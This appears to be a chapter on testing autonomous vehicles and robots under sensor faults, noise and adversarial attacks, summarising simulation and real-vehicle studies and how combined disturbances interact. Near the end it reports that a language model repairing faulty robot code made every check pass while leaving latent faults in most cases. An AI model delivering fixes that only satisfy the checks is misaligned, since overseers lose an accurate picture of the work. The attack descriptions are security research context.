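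Noise levels given in physical units can still contain mistakes. Matos and colleagues' severe satellite positioning noise has a standard deviation of 0.0002 degrees of latitude and longitude, which they give as about 10 m. A degree of latitude is about 111 km, so 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 m.

### Losing one sensor in Autoware

Matos and colleagues used these noise levels to test Autoware, an open-source driving program, in the CARLA simulator. The simulated van had a lidar, a satellite receiver and an inertial unit. The researchers left out the camera because it didn't work in their version of Autoware, and the van ignored traffic lights.

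Each run disturbed one type of measurement by silencing it or adding severe noise. The disturbance began at one of five points on a city route, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing, and lasted until the end of the run. The van had three minutes to reach its destination. In 25 baseline runs with normal noise, it always arrived without incident.

| Measurement | Silent | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|
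| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 timeouts |
| Rotation rate (gyroscope) | 5 successes | 3 collisions, 1 lane or route departure, 1 timeout |
| Acceleration | 5 successes | 5 successes |
| Orientation | 5 successes | 5 successes |
| Satellite position | 5 successes | 5 successes |

The van completed 35 of the 50 disturbed runs, or 70%. Counting the six timeouts as safe outcomes raises the figure to 82%.

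A silent gyroscope did no harm because the software ignored the missing readings and corrected the van's heading by matching lidar points to a map. A noisy gyroscope kept supplying wrong turning rates between those corrections. In 25 runs with the noisy gyroscope, the van never completed the route. It crashed 14 times, left its lane or route five times and ran out of time six times. Outcomes varied even when the noise started at the same point, so one run per condition was not enough to show what would happen.

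Losing lidar data was more dangerous than receiving noisy lidar data. Severe noise made the van stop, but when the data stopped arriving, the van kept driving until it hit something. The lidar had compensated for failures in the other sensors, but no other sensor could replace it.

The satellite receiver's good result also depends on the lidar, because on this route the van located itself mainly by matching lidar points to buildings and other structures. Matos and colleagues warn that satellite positioning could matter more on an open motorway, where there is less to match. They also used random scatter centred on the true position, so the result doesn't cover a steady offset caused by reflected signals or an attacker's false ones.

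### Camera and lidar faults in Apollo

Tian and colleagues tested how well a camera and a lidar compensate for each other's faults in Apollo, Baidu's driving software. Their tool, FADE, can imitate 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults. For each fault, they generated 100 traffic scenarios and repeated the experiment ten times.

FADE first runs a scenario without a fault and continues only if Apollo drives safely. It then adds the fault and searches for harmful settings, such as the angle of a knocked sensor. The search favours settings that bring the car closer to a collision or move it further from its normal path. Violations include collisions, speeding, running a red light, blocking other traffic and failing to arrive on time.

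The table gives the average number of violations for three problems that can affect either sensor.

| Problem | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned on its mounting | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved from its position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo tolerated a misaligned camera because the lidar still measured where objects were, but the camera could not correct the wrong distances from a misaligned lidar. Mist on the camera lens caused 0.2 violations on average and a broken lens caused 34.2, while the least harmful lidar fault caused 51.

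Redundancy helped least when the same problem affected both sensors. Strong light that affected the camera and lidar together made violations much more frequent, because neither sensor could provide the data the other had lost.

When a colour fault gave the camera image a light red tint, Apollo misclassified a green traffic light as red, stopped the car at the junction and blocked traffic. The lidar couldn't correct the error because it doesn't measure colour.

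The counts don't estimate how often these faults cause violations on the road. The 95 violations for a turned lidar show that the search could find harmful angles in nearly every scenario, but a typical knock might turn the lidar by less than that. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the range of settings may affect how easily the search finds violations.

They also tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors. For each disturbance, they selected ten violations from the simulator and repeated the process five times with new selections. On average, 60% of the violations recurred with the covered lens, 62% with confetti, 82% with the turned lidar, 80% with the moved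 lidar and 92% with the torch.

These tests support the simulation results for the five disturbances. But the researchers chose only faults that had caused many violations in simulation, so they did not check whether a real car would tolerate a misaligned camera as well as the simulated car did.

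## Adding adversarial inputs

Attackers can choose the most harmful change available to them, so engineers who test with adversarial inputs have to search for harmful changes as well as apply them.

### The attacker's problem

In symbols, the attacker tries to

maximise E[H(a)] over every a in A.

Here a is one change to what the vehicle senses, A is the set of changes the attacker can make, and H(a) is the harm that a does in one run. H can be 1 for a failed mission and 0 for a successful one, or a finer measure, such as how close the vehicle comes to a pedestrian. The attacker doesn't control traffic, lighting or sensor noise, so E averages over their normal variation.

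Suppose an attacker can hang one of three posters beside the delivery robot's route. Testers can try each poster on 100 trips. If the robot fails on 2, 5 and 30 trips respectively, the highest failure rate is about 30%. Most sets of allowed attacks are too large to test this way. An attacker who can raise or lower 1,000 brightness values by up to 8 levels each has 17¹⁰⁰⁰ options, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Testers can search only a tiny part of such a set, so the worst attack they find gives a lower bound on the possible harm, and finding no harmful attack doesn't prove that the robot is safe.

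The result also depends on the choice of H. The change that best hides a pedestrian in one image may not be the one that most often causes a collision.

### What the threat model allows

The threat model determines which changes belong to A, and it can vary widely. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, attacked the cameras of simulated cars, in some runs by adding false objects to the images. Mohan, Yang and colleagues, in *IMUFUZZER*, studied sound that makes a drone's inertial sensor report false motion.

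| Part of the threat model | False objects in a car's images | Sound aimed at a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No access to the driving network, but the attacker may practise on a similar one | Properties of the sensor and roughly the flight path |
| Point of access | The camera images | The air around the drone |
| Size of change | At most 4 or 8 levels per pixel value | Within limits measured on real sensors |
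| Timing | Every image, every 4th or every 11th | Continuous |
| Number of tries | None on the target | Many in simulation, before the attack |

An attacker has white-box access if they have full knowledge of the model, and black-box access if they can't see inside it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 attacks on visual perception, 20 of which assume white-box access.

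Allowing an attacker a wider range of changes can raise the maximum failure rate but never lower it. A car that fails in 60% of runs when pixels may change by 8 levels is therefore not necessarily weaker than one that fails in 40% when they may change by only 4. More tries also help the attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds 5% of the time, an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at least once in 64% of cases.

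### Pixels, objects and signals

A digital attack changes the image after the camera has recorded it. The attacker can set every pixel exactly and alter each image differently, but needs access to the computer or its data connections.

Placing an object in the scene requires no such access, but the object usually keeps the same pattern as the vehicle approaches, so it has to work at many distances and angles and in different light. Attack designers therefore look for a pattern that works well on average across many views, which may be less harmful than the best pattern for any single view.

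Signals such as light, sound and radio waves act on the sensor itself. They can blur camera images, add false points to a lidar scan or shift a satellite position, again without access to the vehicle's computer. The attacker has less control over the result, because aim, distance and background noise affect it. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and concluded that false lidar objects less than 5 m away remain difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors. This limits the danger, because a vehicle brakes hardest for nearby objects.

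Papers label these attacks differently. Li and colleagues count a torch shone at a camera as a physical attack, while Sahu and colleagues put attacks that exploit sensor hardware in a separate "physics-based" category. Some attacks combine types. Zhang and colleagues describe a printed pattern that has no effect on object detection until sound disturbs the camera's stabiliser.

### From a wrong image to a failed mission

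Fooling one image often does little, because driving software combines information over time. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the sideways position of a parked bicycle by adding 80% of its previous estimate to 20% of the new measurement. If an attacker shifts the bicycle by 50 cm in one image, the estimate moves by 10 cm, and the next correct image reduces the error to 8 cm. If the attacker shifts it in ten images in a row, the error grows to

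50 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 45 cm,

which could be enough to make the robot stop or swerve.

A second sensor can also correct the error. Suppose the robot brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar detects a pedestrian. If an attack hides her from the camera on 90% of approaches, and the lidar independently misses her on 5%, the robot misses her on only 4.5%. But the same rule makes it easier to stop the robot with a false object, since fooling either sensor is enough. It also gives much less protection against an object designed to escape both sensors.

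The controller provides a third chance to recover from an adversarial input, as it does after a brief computing fault. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three earlier attacks that hide objects from detectors. It ran them on four detectors and measured their effects with tracking, planning and control included. It found that limitations in the attacks kept them from reliably causing failures of the whole system.

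Later stages can also make a sustained error worse. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), an attack on cars that share sensor data shifted an object by 0.5 m in each frame. The tracking error grew to about 1.4 m, which led to an average error of roughly 3 to 5 m in the predicted paths of other vehicles. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), an object with a fixed pattern appeared to shift by 0.31 m, then 0.63 m and then 0.91 m as the car's viewing angle changed. The object seemed to be moving into the car's path, and the car braked hard. This single illustrative case shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs.

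The effect of an attack can also depend on the mission. Mohan and colleagues directed the same sound at a real drone's gyroscope on three missions. The drone finished a hovering flight and a straight flight with only minor instability, but it crashed on a route with more varied manoeuvres. Testing only the first two missions would have missed the danger.

### How attacks spread through the software

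Zhang and colleagues drew a graph for each attack they reviewed, showing how an error would have to pass from the sensor through perception, prediction and planning to cause physical harm. Each error is rated for properties such as precision (how closely the attacker can control it) and continuity (how reliably it persists from image to image). An attack that works in fewer than 90% of images, for example, gets at most a medium rating for continuity. Two experts drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. The method helps find steps where an attack might fail, but it doesn't calculate a probability of failure.

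An attack that works on a simplified version of driving software can fail on the full version because of details the simplified one leaves out. One published attack makes a parked car appear to move slightly, so that the prediction software predicts it will pull out. Zhang and colleagues point out that Baidu's Apollo would not predict a path for a stationary car. Apollo also smooths the recorded movements of other vehicles before predicting where they will go next.

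The researchers also used recorded street scenes to demonstrate three ways errors can spread. When they repeatedly switched an object's label between car and motorcycle for half a second, the tracking software discarded the object's history and its predicted path disappeared. Delaying the lidar data by one second made a detector that combines camera and lidar miss a vehicle 10 m ahead. An error of less than 1 m in the self-driving car's own position led the software to predict that another vehicle would accelerate towards it. None of these tests involved a moving vehicle that could react.

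The review found that researchers had evaluated only four of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation with sensor fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors. This is the review's most important finding for testers, because the published success rates of the other 55 attacks don't show whether they would work against a vehicle with several sensors.

### When the camera dominates

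Sensor fusion doesn't protect a vehicle if the software relies mostly on the sensor under attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five designs that combine a camera with radar, two for detecting objects and three for estimating distances. It applies seven types of blur and one lens distortion to the camera images, and corrupts the radar data with wrong distances, false points or missing points. Each test alters only one sensor's data and adds no hardware faults.

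The table shows how each design's accuracy or error changes under four of these conditions. The paper gives two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the first.

| Design and measure | Mild vertical blur | Strong vertical blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection accuracy | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN, detection accuracy | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% |
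| RC-PDA, distance error | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% |
| DORN, distance error | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that mild vertical blur increased Cam&mmWave's distance error by 251%. The same blur increased RC-PDA's error by less than a fifth as much.

The radar changes did less harm because these designs use radar mainly to supplement the camera and discard or give little weight to radar points that don't fit the image. But a design that largely ignores bad radar data may also make little use of good radar data when the camera fails.

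The 25% loss in detection accuracy may understate the loss for a car driving forwards. The researchers altered only the front camera's images. At full strength, six blurs each left RADIANT's accuracy score at about 0.27 and CRN's between 0.35 and 0.36. If those scores include the car's other cameras, the front camera may have become almost useless while the others kept working.

The study doesn't show that radar is harder to attack than a camera. A blurred image and a wrong radar distance can't be compared on a common scale, and the researchers used preset changes instead of searching for the most harmful ones. Some of the blurs also imitate dirt on a lens, so those results apply as much to sensor noise as to attacks. All the data came from recordings, so the study measured perception errors but not mission failures.

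### Attacks on cars in a closed loop

Sahu and colleagues attacked the camera images of simulated cars and let the cars react. They tested two driving networks, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1,130 m route through dense traffic in CARLA. Both networks use lidar as well as cameras, but the researchers attacked only the cameras and added no hardware faults. The attacks blurred the images, added false objects or covered parts of the image with coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference can cause. CARLA supplied 20 images a second, and the attacks altered every image, every fourth image or every eleventh image.

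The results are driving scores out of 100, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser scored 74.2, because Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Each table cell gives the scores for attacks on every image, every fourth image and every eleventh image.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 / 18.0 / 36.0 | 1.5 / 26.1 / 70.0 |
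| False objects, up to 4 levels | 23.4 / 1.1 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 70.0 / 42.0 |
| False objects, up to 8 levels | 5.4 / 21.6 / 60.0 | 50.0 / 35.0 / 42.0 |
| Strips, low severity | 13.0 / 13.0 / 60.0 | 70.0 / 100.0 / 60.0 |
| Strips, medium severity | 69.9 / 100.0 / 21.6 | 100.0 / 42.0 / 70.0 |
| Strips, high severity | 0.3 / 100.0 / 21.6 | 60.0 / 12.6 / 100.0 |

Both networks performed very badly under continuous blur. Transfuser's car hit something 11 times, ran three red lights and completed only 65% of the route. The score for continuous strips at high severity was almost as low because the car got stuck after about 3 m, though it committed no scored infraction.

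The smaller differences are much less certain. Interfuser scored 100 in three of its 18 attacked runs, higher than it scored without an attack, but the strips are unlikely to have improved its driving. Traffic in the simulator varies, and the infraction counts suggest that each condition was run only once. A single collision with another vehicle reduces a perfect score to 60, so one chance collision could explain many of the gaps in the table. Sahu and colleagues conclude that altering about two images a second can make driving hazardous, but measuring how often it does would require repeated runs with and without the attack.

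### Why the attack has to change with the system

Engineers often respond to an attack by adding a defence and then running the same attack again. This can make the defence look stronger than it is. Suppose an attacker can choose from three attacks, which make the delivery robot fail at these invented rates:

| Attack | Original robot | Robot with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
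| C | 30% | 35% |

Attack A causes the most failures in the original robot. If the testers repeat only A, the failure rate seems to fall from 80% to 10%. But an attacker who knows about the defence would switch to B and succeed 55% of the time. The defence therefore lowers the highest of the three failure rates by 25 percentage points, from 80% to 55%.

In symbols, let H(a, S) be the average harm that attack a does to system S. If a₀ is the old attack and S′ is the changed system, then

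H(a₀, S′) ≤ max H(a, S′),

as long as a₀ is still in the allowed set. Testers therefore need to search again after each change, with an attacker who knows about it, and report the worst result from the old and new attacks. The same applies to changes that aren't meant as defences. Retraining a network can make an old attack fail simply because its designers had fitted it to the old weights. The new search should also be at least as thorough as the first, or a lower failure rate may only mean that the testers tried less hard.

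Sahu and colleagues' own defence has not yet been tested this way. It is a detector that compares overlapping camera views and consecutive images, then labels each image as normal or as one of the three attacks. They trained it on one route and tested it on another, where it labelled all 4,450 samples correctly. But the test used the same three types of attack as the training, and they assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require sound or electromagnetic signals too precise to be practical. That argument doesn't apply to the false objects, because they are a digital attack and can be as precise as the attacker likes. They also didn't connect the detector to the cars' controls, so its effect on mission success is unknown.

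*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) reports a more demanding test of a system that protects its perception by choosing new viewpoints. The researchers adapted their attacks to this defence and to the alternatives they compared it with. They attacked the perception network and the viewpoint-choosing component separately, and also the whole system, because attacking everything at once is not always the strongest attack on a defence with many steps.

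### Are digital attacks realistic?

Digital attacks often assume more access than a real attacker would have. Zhang and colleagues question one attack that uses the victim's own lidar data, which an outsider is unlikely to see, to adjust false satellite signals. An attacker who can rewrite camera images inside the computer might also be able to command the brakes directly, which would make subtle changes to the pixels unnecessary.

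Digital attacks can cheaply reveal possible weaknesses before anyone finds a physical way to exploit them. If digital attacks can produce every image that a physical attack could, the worst digital attack is at least as harmful as the worst physical one. This condition may not hold if the test limits how much each pixel can change. For example, blur changes many pixels by more than 8 levels, so a car that resists every change within that limit may still fail when its images are blurred.

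Physical tests can also miss weaknesses. In *Off the Rails* (2026), patches meant to be usable in the real world lowered one driving planner's score by at most 3.3%, but digital attacks degraded the same planner substantially. The patch result is therefore not evidence of general robustness, though a real attacker may not be able to cause the same harm as the digital attacks.

The same study shows why testers should include a random change as a control. In two sets of results, random patches had attack success rates of 44.78% and 55.22%, even though the average driving score fell by only 0.50% in one and rose slightly in the other. An optimised patch with a 50% success rate might therefore be no more effective than a random one.

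Tests on real hardware can help show which digital weaknesses matter in practice, but they are still scarce. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) identifies a critical gap in knowledge about how different attacks affect real autonomous vehicles. It compares attacks on perception with attacks on the vehicle's network in a standard 13-second test, measuring changes in control, computing load and response time. Engineers could use a similar test to check whether a physical object or signal can reproduce the digital attacks that did the most harm in simulation.

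## Combining faults, noise and attacks in one test

A delivery robot can detect a pedestrian with its lidar if an attack hides her from the camera, and with its camera if the lidar fails. Testers who try the attack and the lidar fault on separate trips may conclude that the robot copes with both, but it could still hit her if both happened on the same trip.

Researchers use the word "combined" for three designs that answer different questions.

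| Design | Disturbances in one run | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate campaigns on one system | One | Which disturbance does the most harm by itself? |
| Several disturbances of one kind | For example, a camera failure and a lidar failure | Do similar disturbances make each other worse? |
| Different kinds in the same run | For example, a lidar failure and an attack on the camera | Does a fault or noise change what an attack can do? |

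### Separate campaigns on one driving network

In *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli (2022) tested the driving network Learning by Cheating with attacks and with faults, but never both in the same run. The network steers a simulated car using images from one front camera. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without a collision.

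The researchers made 30 golden runs in each of four scenarios, then repeated them with four attacks that altered every camera image before the network received it. One attack, Spatial Transformation, rotates and shifts the image, while the others change its pixel values. The table shows how many of the 30 runs succeeded.

| Scenario | Golden runs | Spatial Transformation | HopSkipJump | NewtonFool | Basic Iterative Method |
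|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, one turn | 27 | 28 | 27 | 13 | 0 |
| Town 2, one turn | 26 | 26 | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Town 1, several turns | 28 | 26 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Town 2, several turns | 15 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 120 runs | 96 | 97 | 62 | 20 | 0 |

Spatial Transformation had no visible effect. Under the Basic Iterative Method, the car turned right at the start of every run and left the road.

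HopSkipJump did no harm on the single-turn route in Town 1, where the network had been trained, but cut successes from 26 to 15 on the single-turn route in Town 2. Most of the crashes under this attack happened in bad weather. Rain may make the attack more effective, but the experiment can't establish this because the scenarios with several turns also had wetter weather.

In a separate campaign, the researchers replaced values inside the network with random numbers. They call these software faults, though a faulty processor could corrupt the same values. Each condition had 20 runs, five in each of four scenarios.

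| Values replaced | Range of random numbers | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One weight | −1,000 to 1,000 | 16 of 20 |
| One weight | −10,000 to 10,000 | 16 of 20 |
| One neuron's output | −1,000 to 1,000 | 4 of 20 |
| One neuron's output | −10,000 to 10,000 | 0 of 20 |
| One neuron's output in every layer | −50 to 50 | 5 of 20 |
| One neuron's output in every layer | −100 to 100 | 0 of 20 |

The success rate was 80% both with a corrupted weight and in the golden runs. This doesn't prove that the weight faults were harmless, because the fault campaign used different scenarios, for which the paper lists no golden runs. The two campaigns also don't show what would happen if HopSkipJump were used against a car whose network already had a corrupted weight.

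### The eight cells of a full design

To answer that kind of question, testers can switch each disturbance on and off independently. With a fault, noise and an attack, this gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions, or cells. Suppose the delivery robot makes the same number of trips in each cell, with these invented success rates:

| Fault | Noise | Attack | Observed success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
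| No | No | No | 98% | – |
| Yes | No | No | 90% | – |
| No | Yes | No | 93% | – |
| No | No | Yes | 80% | – |
| Yes | Yes | No | 85% | 85.4% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 60% | 73.5% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 76% | 75.9% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 55% | 69.7% |

The predictions assume that each disturbance removes the same share of the remaining successes whether or not the others are present. The fault leaves 90/98 of the clean success rate, the noise 93/98 and the attack 80/98, so the prediction for all three is

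98% × (90/98) × (93/98) × (80/98) = 69.7%.

The interaction is the observed rate minus the predicted rate, here 55 − 69.7 = −14.7 percentage points. If each cell has enough runs to rule out chance, the robot performs worse under the three disturbances together than expected from their separate effects.

In the cells with two disturbances, noise combines with the fault and with the attack almost exactly as predicted, but the fault and the attack together give 60% instead of 73.5%, about 82% of the prediction. Applying the same factor to 69.7% gives 57%, close to the observed 55%, so engineers should first look for a way the fault makes the attack more effective. A campaign that tested only the clean robot, each disturbance alone and all three together would have detected the interaction but not shown which disturbances caused it.

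The average over the eight cells, about 80%, has no practical meaning because half the test trips include an attack and half include a fault, which is unlikely to match any real street. To estimate success in service without an attacker, engineers must weight the four attack-free cells by how often those conditions occur. They can multiply the separate frequencies to get these weights only if the conditions are independent. If it rains on one trip in ten and a lidar connector fails on one trip in 1,000, independence would put both on one trip in 10,000. But if the connector fails only when rain gets into it, both occur on one trip in 1,000. An attacker can wait for rain, so the cell with noise and an attack may matter even where rain is rare.

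### Why the prediction is only a convention

Testers could instead add the losses, which are 8 percentage points from the fault, 5 from the noise and 18 from the attack. The prediction is then 98 − 31 = 67%. Neither rule is guaranteed to be correct.

Testers can draw a firmer conclusion from matched trips. Suppose the robot repeats the same 100 trips in every cell, the outcome depends only on the trip and the disturbances, and a trip that fails without a disturbance also fails with one. Two trips always fail. The fault causes 8 more to fail, the noise 5 and the attack 18.

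If these are all different trips, 33 fail and 67 succeed. If the attack spoils every trip that the fault or the noise would have spoilt, only 20 fail and 80 succeed. A success rate between 67% and 80% can therefore occur without any new kind of failure. At 55%, at least 12 trips fail that no single disturbance would have spoilt.

The choice of rule matters most when failures are rare in some cells and common in others. In the earlier example with two sensors, an attack hid a pedestrian from the camera on 90% of approaches, and the lidar missed her on 5%. Suppose that without an attack, the camera misses her on 2% of approaches. The robot hits her if both sensors miss her, so when the lidar fails completely, the robot hits her whenever the camera misses her.

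| | Lidar working | Lidar failed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.1% hit | 2% hit |
| Attack on the camera | 4.5% hit | 90% hit |

Multiplying success rates predicts 98% × 95.5% / 99.9% = 93.7% success for the attack and the lidar failure together, but the robot succeeds on only 10% of approaches. Comparing failure rates instead shows no interaction, because losing the lidar makes a collision 20 times as likely with or without the attack. Both calculations are correct, so a report that mentions an interaction should give the success rate in every cell and state the rule used to make the prediction.

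### How disturbances change each other's effects

A fault can remove the redundancy that would have defeated an attack, as in the lidar example. The attack and the fault may each look almost harmless in separate security and safety tests, because each test leaves the other sensor intact.

Noise can also hide an attack from a detector. Suppose the delivery robot compares its satellite position with its position on a map and raises an alarm when they differ by more than three standard deviations. On an open street, the standard deviation is 10 cm, so the alarm limit is 30 cm. Between tall buildings, reflected signals increase the standard deviation to 40 cm. If engineers raise the limit to 1.2 m, an attacker can shift the position by 1 m without triggering an alarm on most readings. If they leave it at 30 cm, about 45% of readings trigger a false alarm and the robot hardly moves.

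Noise can also weaken an attack. If the attacker fitted a pattern to clean images, random scatter may stop it from working. In the earlier example of the parked bicycle, an attack that shifted every image by 50 cm moved the robot's estimate by 45 cm after ten images. If scatter defeats the attack in every second image, the error never exceeds 28 cm, because each correct image pulls the estimate back. A fault can block an attack too. For instance, a camera frozen on an old image does not show any false object that appears later.

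If a disturbance already makes every mission fail, adding a second one can't lower the success rate further. In Piazzesi and colleagues' scenarios, the Basic Iterative Method alone left no successes, so adding a fault to it would have shown nothing. Spatial Transformation or HopSkipJump would have been a better choice for a combined test.

The disturbances also have to overlap in time. Suppose a fault lasts two seconds and an attack lasts five, and both start at random moments in a 500-second trip. They overlap on only about 7/500 = 1.4% of trips. The test log would list both disturbances for every trip, even though the robot would nearly always face them one at a time. Timing matters less if the fault comes first and leaves a lasting error, such as a wrong weight in memory.

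Testers must also decide whether the attacker knows about the fault. Keeping the attack fixed isolates the effect of the fault. To test what an informed attacker could do, testers must search for a new attack under each condition, just as they must after engineers add a defence.

### Camera and lidar failures together

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested simultaneous sensor failures on recorded street scenes. They gave 16 types of corrupted data to six networks that detect objects and four that draw a map of the road. All ten networks use both cameras and lidar. Six of the 16 types pair a camera failure with a lidar failure:

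| Camera failure | Lidar failure |
|---|---|
| Some camera views missing | Fewer laser beams |
| Some camera views missing | False points from interference |
| Some camera views missing | Incomplete echoes |
| Some frames lost | Fewer laser beams |
| Some frames lost | False points from interference |
| Some frames lost | Incomplete echoes |

For each type, the researchers calculated the share of its clean accuracy that a network retained, averaged over three levels of severity. Missing camera views, lost frames and incomplete echoes each had little effect on object detection when they occurred alone. The detectors became much less accurate when either camera failure occurred together with incomplete echoes, as expected if camera and lidar data compensate for gaps in each other.

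A system can perform badly under two failures even if they do not interact. Losing laser beams hurt object detection even when the cameras worked perfectly, so a poor score for lost beams and missing images together could come mostly from the lidar. Testers need the results for each failure alone to judge the pair, as in the eight-cell design.

Is-Fusion was the most accurate detector on clean data, with a score of 74.0, but it retained an average of 62.1% of that score over all 16 types of corruption, while CMT started at 72.9 and retained 67.2%. These averages can't show which network performs best under a particular pair of failures, because most of the 16 types are not pairs of separate failures.

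Snow affected the camera and lidar at once and was the worst condition for the map networks, whose accuracy scores fell from 62.5–74.3 to 19–24. A combined test should treat snow as one disturbance affecting both sensors, because treating the two effects as independent would greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

Liu and colleagues did not test attacks or computing faults, and they did not use the networks' output to control a vehicle. Their results show that redundancy in perception can disappear when two sensors fail together, but they do not show how many missions would fail as a result.

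### Pairs of disturbances to a robot arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured mission success rates for a simulated robot arm controlled by the vision-language-action model OpenVLA-OFT. It tested six changes, each alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition. The changes were extra or moved objects, new background textures, different lighting, a moved camera, a different starting position for the arm, and distorted images.

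The table shows five of the pairs. The predictions use the model's 97.1% success rate on the original tasks as the clean rate.

| Pair | Success with each alone | Prediction by multiplying | Prediction by adding losses | Observed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.75% / 57.30% | 50.6% | 46.0% | 37.70% |
| Background and image noise | 85.75% / 71.50% | 63.1% | 60.2% | 51.05% |
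| Lighting and objects | 82.10% / 71.75% | 60.7% | 56.8% | 57.20% |
| Lighting and starting position | 82.10% / 39.10% | 33.1% | 24.1% | 29.65% |
| Camera and starting position | 57.30% / 39.10% | 23.1% | −0.7% | 19.05% |

All 15 pairs did worse than multiplication predicts, by 3.4 to 12.9 percentage points. This holds whatever the clean rate is, because all 15 are below even the lowest possible predictions, which assume a clean rate of 100%.

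Under a rule that adds the losses instead, seven pairs did worse than predicted and eight did better. For the moved camera combined with the new starting position, the rule predicts a success rate below zero, so it can't work when both losses are large.

Fei and colleagues used a measure of their own, which they call the compositionality gap. It simplifies to

Δ = (s₁₂ × s₀ − s₁ × s₂) / (s₀ + s₁ + s₂ + s₁₂)²,

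where s₀ is the success rate with neither change, s₁ and s₂ are the rates with one, and s₁₂ is the rate with both. The gap is zero exactly when multiplication gives the right answer, and negative when the pair does worse. It was negative for every pair. In their statistical tests, 12 of the 15 gaps were too large for chance to be a likely explanation, and the three exceptions all involved lighting.

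The researchers suggest that the model hasn't learned to separate the features that each change affects. This would explain why a new background did little harm alone but much more when the camera had also moved. But their results come from one model, and the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It also included no hardware faults or attacks. Of the six changes, only the image distortions count as sensor noise, and the others alter the task or its surroundings.

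### Faults that stay quiet alone

Software faults offer more extreme examples, because one fault can be harmless until another appears. *ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) injected known faults into the navigation software of a simulated two-wheeled robot and ran it through 21 test scenarios, all of which the correct software passed.

In one pair, the first fault reduced the heading gain from 2.0 to 0.2. This gain controls how strongly the robot steers back towards its route. The second fault removed a limit that slows the robot while it turns.

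| Fault | Scenarios failed |
|---|---|
| Low heading gain | 6 of 21 |
| Missing speed limit | 0 of 21 |
| Both | 16 of 21 |

The missing limit alone made no scenario fail, because the robot turned quickly with the correct gain. With the low gain it turned slowly, so without the limit it kept moving at full speed during the turn and swung far off its route. At least ten scenarios failed only when both faults were present. With both faults, the robot succeeded in 5 of 21 scenarios (24%), whereas multiplying the success rates for each fault alone predicts 15 of 21 (71%).

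Dan calls a fault in a pair "quiet" if it makes no scenario fail unless the other fault is also present. Both faults can be quiet. For example, suppose a robot gets its heading partly from a gyroscope and uses a compass to correct it. Weakening the compass correction does no harm while the gyroscope works, and a gyroscope fault does no harm alone if the normal correction can compensate for it. With both faults, the robot gets a wrong heading and the weakened correction doesn't fix it. The robot would pass every test in a campaign that injected the faults one at a time.

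Quiet faults can also remain after a repair. Dan gave 50 of the two-fault programs to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, and asked it to fix them. The repaired robot passed every check in 49 cases, but the model had removed both faults in only 17. All the faults it left were quiet. More than half were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't state, so leaving them wasn't always a failure of diagnosis. But each one makes the robot more vulnerable to the other fault if that fault returns.

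The pairs don't show how often two random faults interact, because Dan selected pairs that mostly caused failures together. They also contain only software faults. A hardware fault could weaken the compass correction in the same way, and an attack could make the gyroscope report false rotation, but Dan did not test either.

### Choosing fewer combinations

The number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 trips per cell, the eight-cell design needs 800 trips. If the fault, the noise and the attack each have three strengths as well as "off", the design has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells and needs 6,400 trips.

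Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of settings appears together in at least one test. For the delivery robot's three disturbances, four tests are enough:

| Test | Fault | Noise | Attack | Success in the invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | 98% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 85% |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | 60% |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | 76% |

These tests include the harmful combination of fault and attack, but never all three disturbances together. They are also a poor basis for measuring the effect of each disturbance separately. The average success rate is 80.5% in the two tests with noise and 79% in the two without, so noise seems to help slightly. In the full design, noise lowers the average from 82% to 77.25%. The four tests give a misleading result because the one that combines fault and attack has no noise, which pulls down the average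 for the tests without noise.

Higher-order selection covers every combination of three, four or more settings. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (Ahmed, Enoiu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a manufacturing system with three types of camera and two options each for its robot interface, sensor and network cable. Testing every possible configuration takes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 tests, but 12 are enough to include every combination of any three settings.

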